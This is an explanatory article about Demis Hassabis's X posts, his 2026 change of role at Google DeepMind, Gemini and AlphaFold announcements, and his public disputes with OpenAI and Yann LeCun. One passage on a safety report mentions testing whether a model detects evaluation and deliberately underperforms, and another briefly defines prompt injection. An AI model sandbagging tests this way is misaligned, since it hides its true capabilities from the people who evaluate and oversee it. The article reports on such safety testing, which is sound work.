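# Demis Hassabis's X account and Google DeepMind's public messages about AGI

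## The account, its author and what it posts

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind, later called Google DeepMind, and ran it until August 2026. He uses his personal X account, @demishassabis, to announce Google's AI models and his laboratory's scientific results, to argue with other researchers, and occasionally to say what he expects from AI. Google DeepMind also has an official account, but readers often take Hassabis's posts as a guide to the company's views and plans.

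Hassabis was born in London in 1976. He was a chess prodigy, then a video game designer, and in 2009 he completed a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. A year later he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in January 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Demis Hassabis*. The biography lists DeepMind's best-known results as AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Since 2021 Hassabis has also run Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

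### AlphaFold, Gemini and AGI

In July 2022 Hassabis announced on X that DeepMind was giving away predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, "almost the entire protein universe". The predictions came from AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does in the body. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence.

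Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models, which can hold a conversation, write software and interpret pictures or sound. Hassabis announced the first version in December 2023. Each generation has a number and comes in several variants, such as the smaller Flash models, so his posts contain many different model names.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and Hassabis sets the bar higher than many people do. He means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, including original thought. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes a test he proposed in February 2026. An AI would be given everything scientists knew before 1901 and nothing later, to see whether it could work out for itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. High scores on fixed benchmarks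 would not count. Others in the industry use the term more loosely, and 程 remarks drily that a competitor's AGI had already "arrived" the month before. A forecast from Hassabis is therefore hard to compare with one from another laboratory unless both define the term.

### Audience and subjects

The account had about 1.1 million followers in June 2026. SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Demis Hassabis's profile on X*, an analytics page updated on 3 December, gives 1,967,273 followers and 3,387 posts. Some of this steep six-month rise may be an artefact, because the two figures come from different trackers, but Hassabis also published his most widely seen post and changed jobs in between. The account is much older than Gemini. Upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, has a post from July 2021 in which he praises a review of AlphaFold 2.

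Follower numbers are a poor guide to how many people see any one post. SuperX records 15.8 million views for the post with his July 2026 essay on AGI and its regulation, and 11.6 million for a reply to the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025. The post on the launch of Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 got just under a million.

In June 2026 the news site Digg used an automated classifier to sort 180 of Hassabis's recent posts by topic. Gemini models were the most common topic, at 34.2%. AI for science made up 23.6%, and game benchmarks, which test AI models by having them play games, made up 12.2%. Another 11.4% went to Genie, a line of "world models" that generate virtual environments a user can explore, and 4.2% to AlphaFold. The listed topics do not include AGI timelines or safety.

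The absence of AGI and safety from the listed topics doesn't show that the account rarely posts about them. The five shares add up to 85.6%, so about a seventh of the material falls outside them, and posts about AGI or safety could be there. Such posts could also be counted under the listed topics, since a classifier may well put a post that presents a new Gemini model as a step towards AGI under Gemini. The categories also overlap, because AlphaFold is an example of AI for science. Only one of the five percentages corresponds to a whole number of posts out of 180 (12.2% is 22 posts), which suggests that the software split posts between topics or weighted them in some way.

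Even if Digg had drawn its 180 posts at random, the Gemini share would be uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction. Digg used recent posts instead, and their topics depend partly on what Google is launching. Google had held its annual developer conference in May, and Hassabis was promoting a new model, Gemini Omni, that month.

The count suggests that Hassabis mostly posted about products and research results in the first half of 2026. It doesn't measure which posts mattered, because the classifier gives a joke the same weight as a policy proposal. It also excludes the July essay, which came too late. Among the posts that SuperX reproduces, the essay has the most likes (about 23,400), followed by the announcement of his new job (21,400) and a May post about $2.1 billion in new funding for Isomorphic Labs (21,200). The most-liked post about a Gemini launch has 13,300.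 His audience seems to care less about model launches than the number of posts about them would suggest.

### The change of role in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of CEO of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He and Sundar Pichai, the CEO of Google and Alphabet, announced the change in two notes to staff, which Google published on its blog as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took charge of it as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and nobody took over the title of CEO. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams, according to the notes as quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Hassabis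 kept his job at Isomorphic Labs and was to continue advising Kavukcuoglu and working with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters".

Hassabis told staff that he had been working towards AGI all his life and that "like many of you, I feel it is close at hand", but he gave no date. The company's explanation for his change of role was that, with AGI near, he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping AGI.

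Reporters offered other reasons. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported the news in the context of Google's struggle to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cited company sources who partly blamed low morale for the delay of the Gemini 3.5 Pro model. The most detailed account, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that in one week in June the laboratory lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Three unnamed engineers told Nolan that the reshuffle moved power from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. A Google spokesperson disputed that, saying Hassabis would stay in London and the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

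*Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different account. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had pushed him out. They said he had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year and got little satisfaction from being a technology executive rather than a scientist. Peers went further in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, arguing that the news "doesn't mean much" because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day.

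There is good evidence that the handover was gradual. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported a June 2025 memo in which Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect and a senior vice president. By August 2026, Kavukcuoglu had answered directly to Pichai for more than a year. The handover may still have ended abruptly because a model was late and senior people were leaving, a less flattering explanation that the timing seems to support. But the evidence for this comes mainly from anonymous employees, and Google rejects part of what they say.

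Google's share price fell on the day of the news, by 4% according to Albergotti and by around 5% according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day, so the effects of the two announcements can't be separated. The blogger Gruber (2026) was not persuaded by the company's tone. He counted the word "momentum" in three of Pichai's 30 sentences and suspected that a company with that much momentum would not need to mention it so often.

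In Nolan, a former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen", and an engineer could not recall him ever walking around the part of the office where the Gemini team worked. Google replied that he was present and often in the London office. If the employees are right, Hassabis had become a rather distant figure to some of the people building Gemini well before his title changed, even as he introduced each new model to the public on X.

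His profile text on X changed when his job did. In June it still included the words "working on AGI". By October it gave his new titles. The December version lists him as Nobel laureate, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet, and founder and CEO of Isomorphic Labs, and ends "Trying to understand the nature of reality...". It no longer mentions AGI, but this probably means very little, because he was telling interviewers in the same month that AGI was getting closer.

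### The account and Google's other channels

The announcement of 5 August appeared on both Google's blog and Hassabis's X account. The blog page is timestamped 16:00 UTC, and Hassabis (2026) posted a shorter version on X less than five minutes later, with a link to the blog. His post included the new job titles, the name of his successor, a rocket emoji, the line about working towards AGI all his life and the phrase "pivotal moment". It left out the blog's statement that he believes AGI is close at hand.

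SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Google DeepMind's profile on X* quotes the company account's description of itself as "a team of scientists, engineers, ethicists and more" and lists its audience as "1M". The site also shows "1M" for Hassabis's 1.97 million followers, so these figures don't show which account is bigger. On 8 September 2026, both accounts promoted AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of the predicted effects of every possible single-letter change in human DNA. The company posted first, and Hassabis quoted its post about an hour later, adding a few sentences of his own. SuperX lists about 9,700 likes for his post and 5,000 for the company's. His post seems to have spread the news further, though this is one case and the site may not have taken the two counts at the same time.

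Hassabis also discusses AGI in interviews, where someone else chooses the questions. His newest forecast came from one, so his X account alone is not enough to follow his timelines. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, according to both 程 and Dobler's *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor* (2026). 程 adds that Hassabis had long said five to ten years, and had shortened this to three to five at the start of 2026.

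People treat Hassabis's personal posts as company statements mostly because he writes many of them that way. He announces products in the first person plural and tells subscribers what they can use and when. On 12 September he backed an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, and called the July essay he had published in his own name "our proposal". He didn't explain who "our" referred to, and a reader could fairly take it to mean Google DeepMind.

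Other posts are plainly his alone. On 15 November he congratulated Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Google, on the catch of a Starship rocket ("True alien tech"). A year earlier he had joked about needing two pillows to reach across the chessboard as a boy. His posts about when AGI will come or how governments should handle it are harder to classify. A cautious reader would treat them as the opinions of a very well-informed insider, binding on Google only where the company has repeated them.

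Since August, Hassabis has been announcing work he no longer runs, which is another reason for care. His posts have hardly changed. On 30 September he introduced Gemini 4 Argon as "our new Frontier AI model", at first for governments and trusted cyber defenders, and on 13 October he announced its release to paying subscribers. On 17 November he reported $5 billion in funding for Isomorphic Labs, which he still runs, and a day later he was "excited to launch" Gemini 4 Neon. His profile listed the same roles on 3 December.

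## Posts announcing Gemini models and scientific results

Hassabis's posts about new Gemini models are short, and some contain almost no information. News sites and traders still read them closely, as they did in the days before Gemini 3 was released in November 2025.

### Gemini 3

By the middle of that month, people on Reddit and X were reporting that they had spotted the unreleased model in some of Google's products. Others were betting on its release date on Polymarket, a prediction market, where traders put the chance of a release on 22 November at about 69%. When a post on X showed these odds, Sundar Pichai replied with two thinking-face emojis.

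Malik (2025), in *Google Gemini 3 Dropping This Month?*, reported that Pichai's reply was fuelling speculation among small investors and developers. The article appeared on Stocktwits, a site where small investors discuss shares, but the site's own figures for Alphabet that morning showed "neutral" sentiment and a "normal" volume of messages.

Hassabis gave an interview on 17 November, the day before Gemini 3 was released. A few hours later, late at night in London, he posted: "It's nearly 3 here, my favourite part of the night shift… locked in...", with flexed-arm and rocket emojis. *Demis Hassabis on Gemini 3, world models, and the AI bubble* (Heath, 2025) reproduces the text. The "3" could refer to the hour or the model. The post didn't name Gemini, give a date or make any claims about the model's abilities.

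The post still became news. A short item on telecomlive.in, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis hints Google's biggest AI launch of 2025*, called it a "cryptic hint" that had sent the AI community "into overdrive". The post offered nothing else to report, so the item added the Polymarket odds and Pichai's emojis. These were hardly independent evidence, since Pichai was replying to the odds and bettors could read everything that Google's staff posted. The joke still gave readers some information, because Hassabis knew the release date and they didn't.

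Malik describes the contract as a bet that Google would release the model on 22 November itself. Google released it four days earlier, so the bettors lost if that description is right, but won if the contract covered any release up to that date.

Heath said that Google employees "all the way up to Sundar Pichai" had been hyping the model on X "like they worked at OpenAI". Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, described weeks of "vague posting, and wink emojis". The night-time post was therefore one of many, and it looks more like part of a promotional campaign than a slip caused by tiredness. Neither reporter shows that anyone at Google coordinated the posts.

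The model card for Gemini 3, which describes the model and lists its test results, leaked early on 18 November. Google released the model later that day and put it into Search immediately, a first for a new Gemini model. Goldman's report is timestamped 4 p.m. London time, about thirteen hours after Hassabis's post.

Google said that Gemini 3 beat its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every major test of reasoning and had gone through the company's most thorough safety evaluations so far. It also said the model flattered users less and better resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Beating an older model from the same company is a fairly low bar, but Heath reported that, by early accounts, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model "at just about everything". Goldman thought it was too soon to say. None of these results could confirm or refute anything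 Hassabis claimed in his post.

The post also doesn't explain Alphabet's share price. By the morning of 17 November, the shares had already risen 46% in 2025, the largest rise among the "Magnificent Seven" large American technology firms, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had just disclosed a $4.3 billion holding in Alphabet. A new model in Google Search is also a much more likely reason to buy shares than a line about a night shift. Hassabis's post, the leak and the release all came between the close of trading on Monday and late morning in New York on Tuesday, so nobody could separate their effects on Tuesday's price.

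### Gemini 3 Flash

On 17 December 2025 Hassabis recommended Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model, to users of the Gemini app. He called it "shockingly speedy and smart" and the best model "pound-for-pound", presumably meaning for its size or cost. To check that claim, a reader would need prices, speeds and test scores for Flash and its competitors.

Blockchain.News' *Gemini 3 Flash fast mode highlighted by Demis Hassabis* (2025) pointed out that the post had none of these. The site, which covers cryptocurrency, also noted that Hassabis had not mentioned any crypto tokens, then gave trading advice for three of them. For Render, it named $4.80 as the price at which buyers might step in and $6.00 as a target for day traders, and it recommended stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls too far.

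The article said it had no live data. Its market figures were dated November and December 2024, so anyone who followed the advice would have traded on year-old prices. Its main precedent was a 12% rise in a token called FET after unspecified AI announcements, and the post gave no reason to expect a repeat.

### Gemini 4 Argon

When Gemini 4 came out in the autumn of 2026, Hassabis no longer ran model development. Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's two technical co-leads, had also left on the day of the August reshuffle. The other, Oriol Vinyals, went with him to start a company, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. Pichai's memo mentioned only Dean and one other founder, Sanjay Ghemawat.

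In *Gemini 4 Argon*, published on Google's blog on 30 September, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the model as a system for coding, office work and cyber defence. Hassabis's post that day described a restricted first release, which fits Google's own account. According to the summary of that account in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026), defenders received Argon through the Fairwind Program, and Google was using their feedback to adjust the model's safeguards before a wider release.

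The wider release came on 13 October, when people on Google's Pro and Ultra plans got Argon in the Gemini app. Hassabis announced it for paying subscribers, which was more accurate than the browser title of Kavukcuoglu's second *Gemini 4 Argon* post (2026), "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". Developers could pay by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) gives the introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both to double after 30 November.

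Hassabis had called Argon a "Frontier AI model", meaning one of the most capable available. Google's main evidence is that Argon ranks first on the Vals Index, which tests models on work in finance, law, tax and coding. The company also reported that its engineers submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents when they used Argon in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. The drop in undone changes is more informative, because engineers can raise the number of submissions by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Both figures come from Google staff using Google tools, so other companies may see different results.

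A launch post is too short to settle whether Google was right to release the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the risk that people will misuse Argon for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It includes tests by outside organisations and a section on whether the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, which would make it look safer in the other tests than it is.

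Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes Reuters, which described the release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. The Gemini app had nonetheless grown from 650 million monthly users at the launch of Gemini 3 to more than 950 million by August, as Pichai and Hassabis told staff.

### AlphaFold and its successors

The scientific posts contain more information, often including a very large number. Hassabis's AlphaFold post of July 2022, for example, gave a figure of 200 million protein structures. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he explained that these were the structures of the proteins then known to science, and that AlphaFold had learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out in the laboratory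 over thirty to forty years.

The AlphaFold database contains more than 1,300 predictions for every structure AlphaFold learned from. Each part of a prediction has a confidence score, so biologists can see which parts to distrust, but nobody has checked most of the predictions by experiment. Hassabis said AlphaFold's approximation was "at least good enough for practical purposes", a more modest claim than the post's phrase "protein universe". He also said that AlphaFold 2, the version behind the database, essentially gives a static snapshot, whereas proteins in the body move and change shape as they interact.

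AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts how a protein binds to another protein, to DNA or RNA, or to a small molecule such as a drug. Many researchers objected when the paper appeared in *Nature* without the program's code, because they couldn't properly check the results or build on them. The company released the code for academic use six months later. AlphaFold 3 is limited to interactions in pairs, while a living cell depends on long cascades involving many molecules. Hassabis hopes to model a single pathway next, then a yeast cell and eventually a whole organism, so that biologists could explore ideas on a computer and confirm them in the laboratory.

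In September 2026, Hassabis promoted AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of predicted effects for 9 billion single-letter DNA changes. That is roughly every possible change, since the genome has about three billion letters and each could change into any of three others. The size of the database therefore doesn't show how accurate its predictions are, and its value depends on how often they match what happens in real cells. Researchers can use it without knowing how to code, which is a clear practical advantage.

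Google also announced a model that month that tracks methane leaks from space. Google says the model detects 50% more emissions than human experts and has found over 23,000 previously unmapped plumes. A detector can report more leaks because it is more sensitive or because it raises more false alarms, so the comparison needs counts of both correct detections and false alarms.

### From AlphaFold to AGI

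Hassabis often presents results like these as a preview of what AI will do for science. He makes this case at length in the Academy interview with James Manyika, a senior Google executive who was unlikely to be sceptical.

Hassabis thinks that things that survive for a long time, such as mountains or planetary orbits, tend to have a stable structure that a neural network may be able to learn. An average protein could in principle fold into about 10^300 different shapes, and trying them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold instead learned from known structures which shapes are plausible, and it searches only among those. AlphaGo dealt with the 10^170 possible positions in Go in much the same way. Hassabis suspects that this approach would work for most natural systems, which leads naturally to the high expectations for AI in medicine and energy that he expresses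 in the interview and again in his July 2026 essay.

Manyika objected that some problems are too hard for any computer. The open question known as P versus NP is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Hassabis suspects that it can't. He replied that training does an enormous amount of computing in advance, so the network can then find approximate answers quickly. That is reasonable for proteins, since evolution presumably favoured ones that fold reliably, but it doesn't address P versus NP, which concerns exact answers in every case, even the hardest.

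The argument from AlphaFold to AGI is weaker. Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding has all three, and he says many other problems do too, including fusion, weather and materials design. But his laboratory picks problems because they suit its methods, so its successes are a poor guide to how AI will do on the rest of science.

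Choosing a good research question has no agreed score for an AI system to maximise. Hassabis calls this the hardest part of science and told Manyika that AI systems "certainly" could not yet do it at the level of human experts, but he expects this ability of AGI. AlphaFold is excellent evidence that AI can search for an answer once people have defined the problem, but it offers very little evidence about whether a general system will think of new problems.

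Results from general models provide some more direct evidence. Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google says that Argon made xTB, a quantum chemistry program, 2.3 times faster. Speeding up a program is much less than discovering something with it, but it would help scientists who spend weeks waiting for calculations, even if AGI never arrived. A general system could also run AlphaFold and similar specialised programs itself, as tools.

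Even a very capable AGI might not spread its benefits the way AlphaFold did. Researchers everywhere could use the protein database because DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute made it free. Google released Argon first to selected defenders and then to paying customers. It had a decent reason for the initial restriction, because a model that helps defenders find flaws in software can also help attackers. Such reasons are likely to become stronger as systems become more capable.

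Hassabis's timeline has also shifted. In the Academy interview, published in early 2026, he said that "for the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool, with human experts still supplying the hypotheses. In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI makes technological change too fast to predict. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, and by his definition AGI would form its own hypotheses. That is hard to reconcile with thinking of AI as a tool for the next decade. AlphaFold's main results were years old by then, so they can't account for the change. If anything justifies the shorter forecast,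 it has to be the recent progress of general models such as Gemini.

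## Public disputes with OpenAI researchers and Yann LeCun

Gemini's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad led to a public disagreement with OpenAI, which had reached the same score and announced it first. Hassabis criticised OpenAI again in October, over a claim about unsolved mathematical problems. In December he argued with the AI researcher Yann LeCun about whether general intelligence exists.

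### The Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025

The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, with six problems worth seven points each. Experimental models from both companies solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Of the 630 human contestants, only six solved the sixth problem completely and 55 others earned partial credit, according to Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

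Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered the Olympiad, which certified its result. OpenAI tried the problems on its own and had three former medallists mark the answers. Its researcher Alexander Wei posted the score on X on Saturday 19 July, and Google announced its own on Monday.

By then a rumour was going round that Google's publicity department had delayed the announcement over the weekend. Willison repeated it, then corrected himself after Hassabis wrote on X that "we didn't announce on Friday because we respected the IMO Board's original request". Hassabis said the board wanted "all AI labs" to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He added that Google now had permission to publish. He called this "an aside" and didn't name OpenAI, but most readers must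 have known he meant it.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had spoken to a board member before publishing. The board member asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and OpenAI did, posting at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, where the contest took place. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," Brown wrote. He also explained why OpenAI had not entered. About two months earlier, the organisers had invited it to a version of the contest that used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an alternative.

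The organisers had originally asked the cooperating companies to publish on 28 July, a week after Google did, according to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online. Gregor Dolinar, the president of the Olympiad's board, told Reuters that the competition had allowed those companies to publish on Monday. Google therefore kept to the rules, and Hassabis was open about having permission. But he did not mention the original date, so anyone who read only his post would think Google had waited as long as the board first asked. The organisers had brought the date forward, presumably because OpenAI's announcement had left little reason to keep the others quiet.

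Hassabis was right about Google's own conduct. His phrase "all AI labs" is harder to defend, because the request went to companies that were cooperating with the Olympiad, and Brown says OpenAI never received it. Both men could be telling the truth if the board member answered OpenAI informally without mentioning the arrangement with the other companies. OpenAI could also easily have asked what its competitors had agreed to.

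Google's official result was better verified, because the Olympiad's own graders marked its answers, although OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check. The two models scored equally but were prepared differently. Google gave its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems, whereas OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the contest. If that is true, OpenAI's result was slightly better evidence of general ability.

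Both results were a large improvement on Google's silver medal in 2024, when people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 both models worked in ordinary language, without tools or the internet, and Google's finished within the contest's time limit.

### The Erdős problems, October 2025

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of problems, some of them notoriously difficult. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them and labels each one open or solved. "Open" means that Bloom personally doesn't know of a paper with a solution. Somebody may have solved the problem decades ago in an obscure journal, or while working on something else and using different terms.

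GPT-5, then OpenAI's main language model, was good at finding such papers. On 11 October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote that it had solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". Less than a week later he announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to a batch of problems. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that the model had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" problems and made progress on eleven others, and that all of these had been "open for decades".

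Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained what his label meant (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing solutions that he had missed. Hassabis responded, "this is embarrassing". LeCun wrote, "Hoisted by their own GPTards" (quoted in The Decoder). Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

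Bubeck also deleted his post and said that people had misunderstood him. A few days later he wrote a long defence, which Marcus quotes in part in *Erdosgate*. Bubeck wrote that he had been excited about how GPT-5 could help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand our existing body of knowledge", and had not meant that AI was discovering new results on its own. He said he had intended the line about a problem solved 20 years ago as "tongue-in-cheek", but now saw that the moment called for "a more serious tone".

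Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote that he knew nobody who believed Bubeck's retreat. That seems a little harsh. Bubeck had written plainly on 11 October that GPT-5 had found an old solution, so anyone who had seen that post could have guessed what "found" meant the following week. But the earlier post also shows that he knew the difference between finding an old solution and producing a new one, and most of the roughly 100,000 people who saw the later post had probably not read it. Weil's wording is harder to excuse, because a problem with a published solution is not "previously unsolved", however one reads "found".

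Hassabis was therefore right that OpenAI had embarrassed itself, though the work was useful. Bloom said GPT-5's ability to search the literature was impressive enough without exaggeration. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao also thought AI could help most in the near term with time-consuming tasks like this.

AI has since proved major results that had been open for decades and had no previously published solutions, so the episode does not show what AI can do in mathematics today.

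### A critic of hype who is also a competitor

Hassabis's three words got longer-lasting press coverage than Bloom's explanation. In December 2025, Will Douglas Heaven opened his MIT Technology Review article *How social media encourages the worst of AI boosterism* with Hassabis's words. The article uses the Erdős affair as its main example of researchers posting big claims on X before anyone has checked them. Nusca had illustrated his own account with a photograph of Hassabis, although Bloom had found the mistake.

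Journalists liked the quotation, probably because it was short and rude and came from a Nobel laureate. But it contained no evidence, and readers had to turn to Bloom, who was not selling an AI model, to learn what was wrong with OpenAI's claim.

Hassabis had a competitive interest in disputing OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems. He ran one of OpenAI's closest competitors, which had lost much of the publicity for its Olympiad result to OpenAI three months earlier. By the time Heaven's article came out, he had also helped promote Gemini 3 with a joke about a night shift. His interest doesn't make him wrong about the Erdős problems. A competitor has both the expertise and the motive to catch a false claim, which helps readers. But he has much less reason to point out Google's exaggerations, so his silence about a Google claim isn't evidence that it is sound.

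### LeCun's case against general intelligence, December 2025

LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. In December 2025 he was leaving Meta, where he had led AI research, to start his own company. He called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to humans.

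LeCun's main example was chess. A strong chess program examines an enormous number of possible continuations, and people have neither the speed nor the memory to do that, so in his words, "We suck." He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers can easily do some things people find hard, such as calculus, but do poorly at physical skills that any cat has. He thought that anyone who expected AGI within a year or two was "completely delusional" and that language models would not lead to it.

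Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Most of his reply is in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that brains are still "extremely general". He argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that both brains and the large models behind products like Gemini are "approximate Turing Machines". On the chess example, he said that people may play imperfectly, but they invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

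In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, worked with Marcus Hutter to define "universal intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. A universally intelligent system would have to do well at practically everything. Hassabis made the weaker claim that the brain could learn practically anything given unlimited resources.

LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, but he maintained his position. A report of the exchange on Webull, an investor site, summarised his reply under the heading that he considered humans "extremely specialized". LeCun granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in principle compute anything a computer can. But he said this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems, and that efficiency matters when time is limited, as it is for a person playing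 chess.

### No free lunch and Turing machines

Hassabis's concession about specialisation comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation methods in 1997. According to the theorem, no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every string of zeros and ones is equally likely, any rule for guessing the next digit will be right half the time. A rule can beat chance only if some strings are more likely than others and the rule suits the likelier ones. Learning works in practice because the world contains regularities, and every successful learner relies on assumptions about them.

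The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it allows one that is good at nearly everything people care about, because real problems make up a tiny and unusually orderly share of all possible ones. Hassabis could therefore accept the theorem without giving up his claim about brains.

A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed list of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. Hassabis wrote "approximate" because a brain has no endless tape.

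This argument supports his case less than he suggested. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would also be a Turing machine, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. A machine that can run any program also still has to learn which one is right, and examples alone may not be enough to identify it. Above all, LeCun's complaint was about what brains can do with the time and memory they have, so an argument that assumes unlimited amounts of both doesn't address it.

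LeCun and his co-authors made this objection in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which replies to Hassabis by name. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but say that such equivalence would make no difference, because real brains can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They think people can't perceive their own blind spots and so don't notice this limit.

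LeCun has long used vision to show how small a fraction of all possible tasks a brain could perform. The nerve from the eye to the brain has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A visual task amounts to answering yes or no for each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain with a hundred trillion connections, each storing 32 bits, could be in at most about 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. The exponent in the number of tasks has about 300,000 digits, and the exponent for the brain has 16.

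The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that brains are not universal, which Hassabis had already accepted. It doesn't show whether they are narrow or broad on the problems that actually arise, because nearly all of the tasks it counts are lists of yeses and noes with no pattern. No computer could store such a list, and nobody would have any use for it.

Hassabis's less technical argument is better. Our ancestors had no need for algebra or aircraft, yet people with much the same brains produced both. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved for and poorly outside it. They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it isn't especially hard to write a program that beats him easily. But people wrote those programs, and they use writing and computers to get around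 the limits of their own memory. That ability looks fairly general.

LeCun was right, then, that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, and Hassabis was right that human abilities reach far beyond what evolution required. Whether that is enough to call them "general" is partly a question of taste, and it matters less to AGI than the heated exchange suggests. Hassabis defines AGI by the cognitive abilities of the human brain, so a machine could meet his definition even if LeCun is right that those abilities are specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition is inconsistent because it calls something general while limiting it to what people can do, and only to "cognitive" tasks. Their objection is to the name and gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

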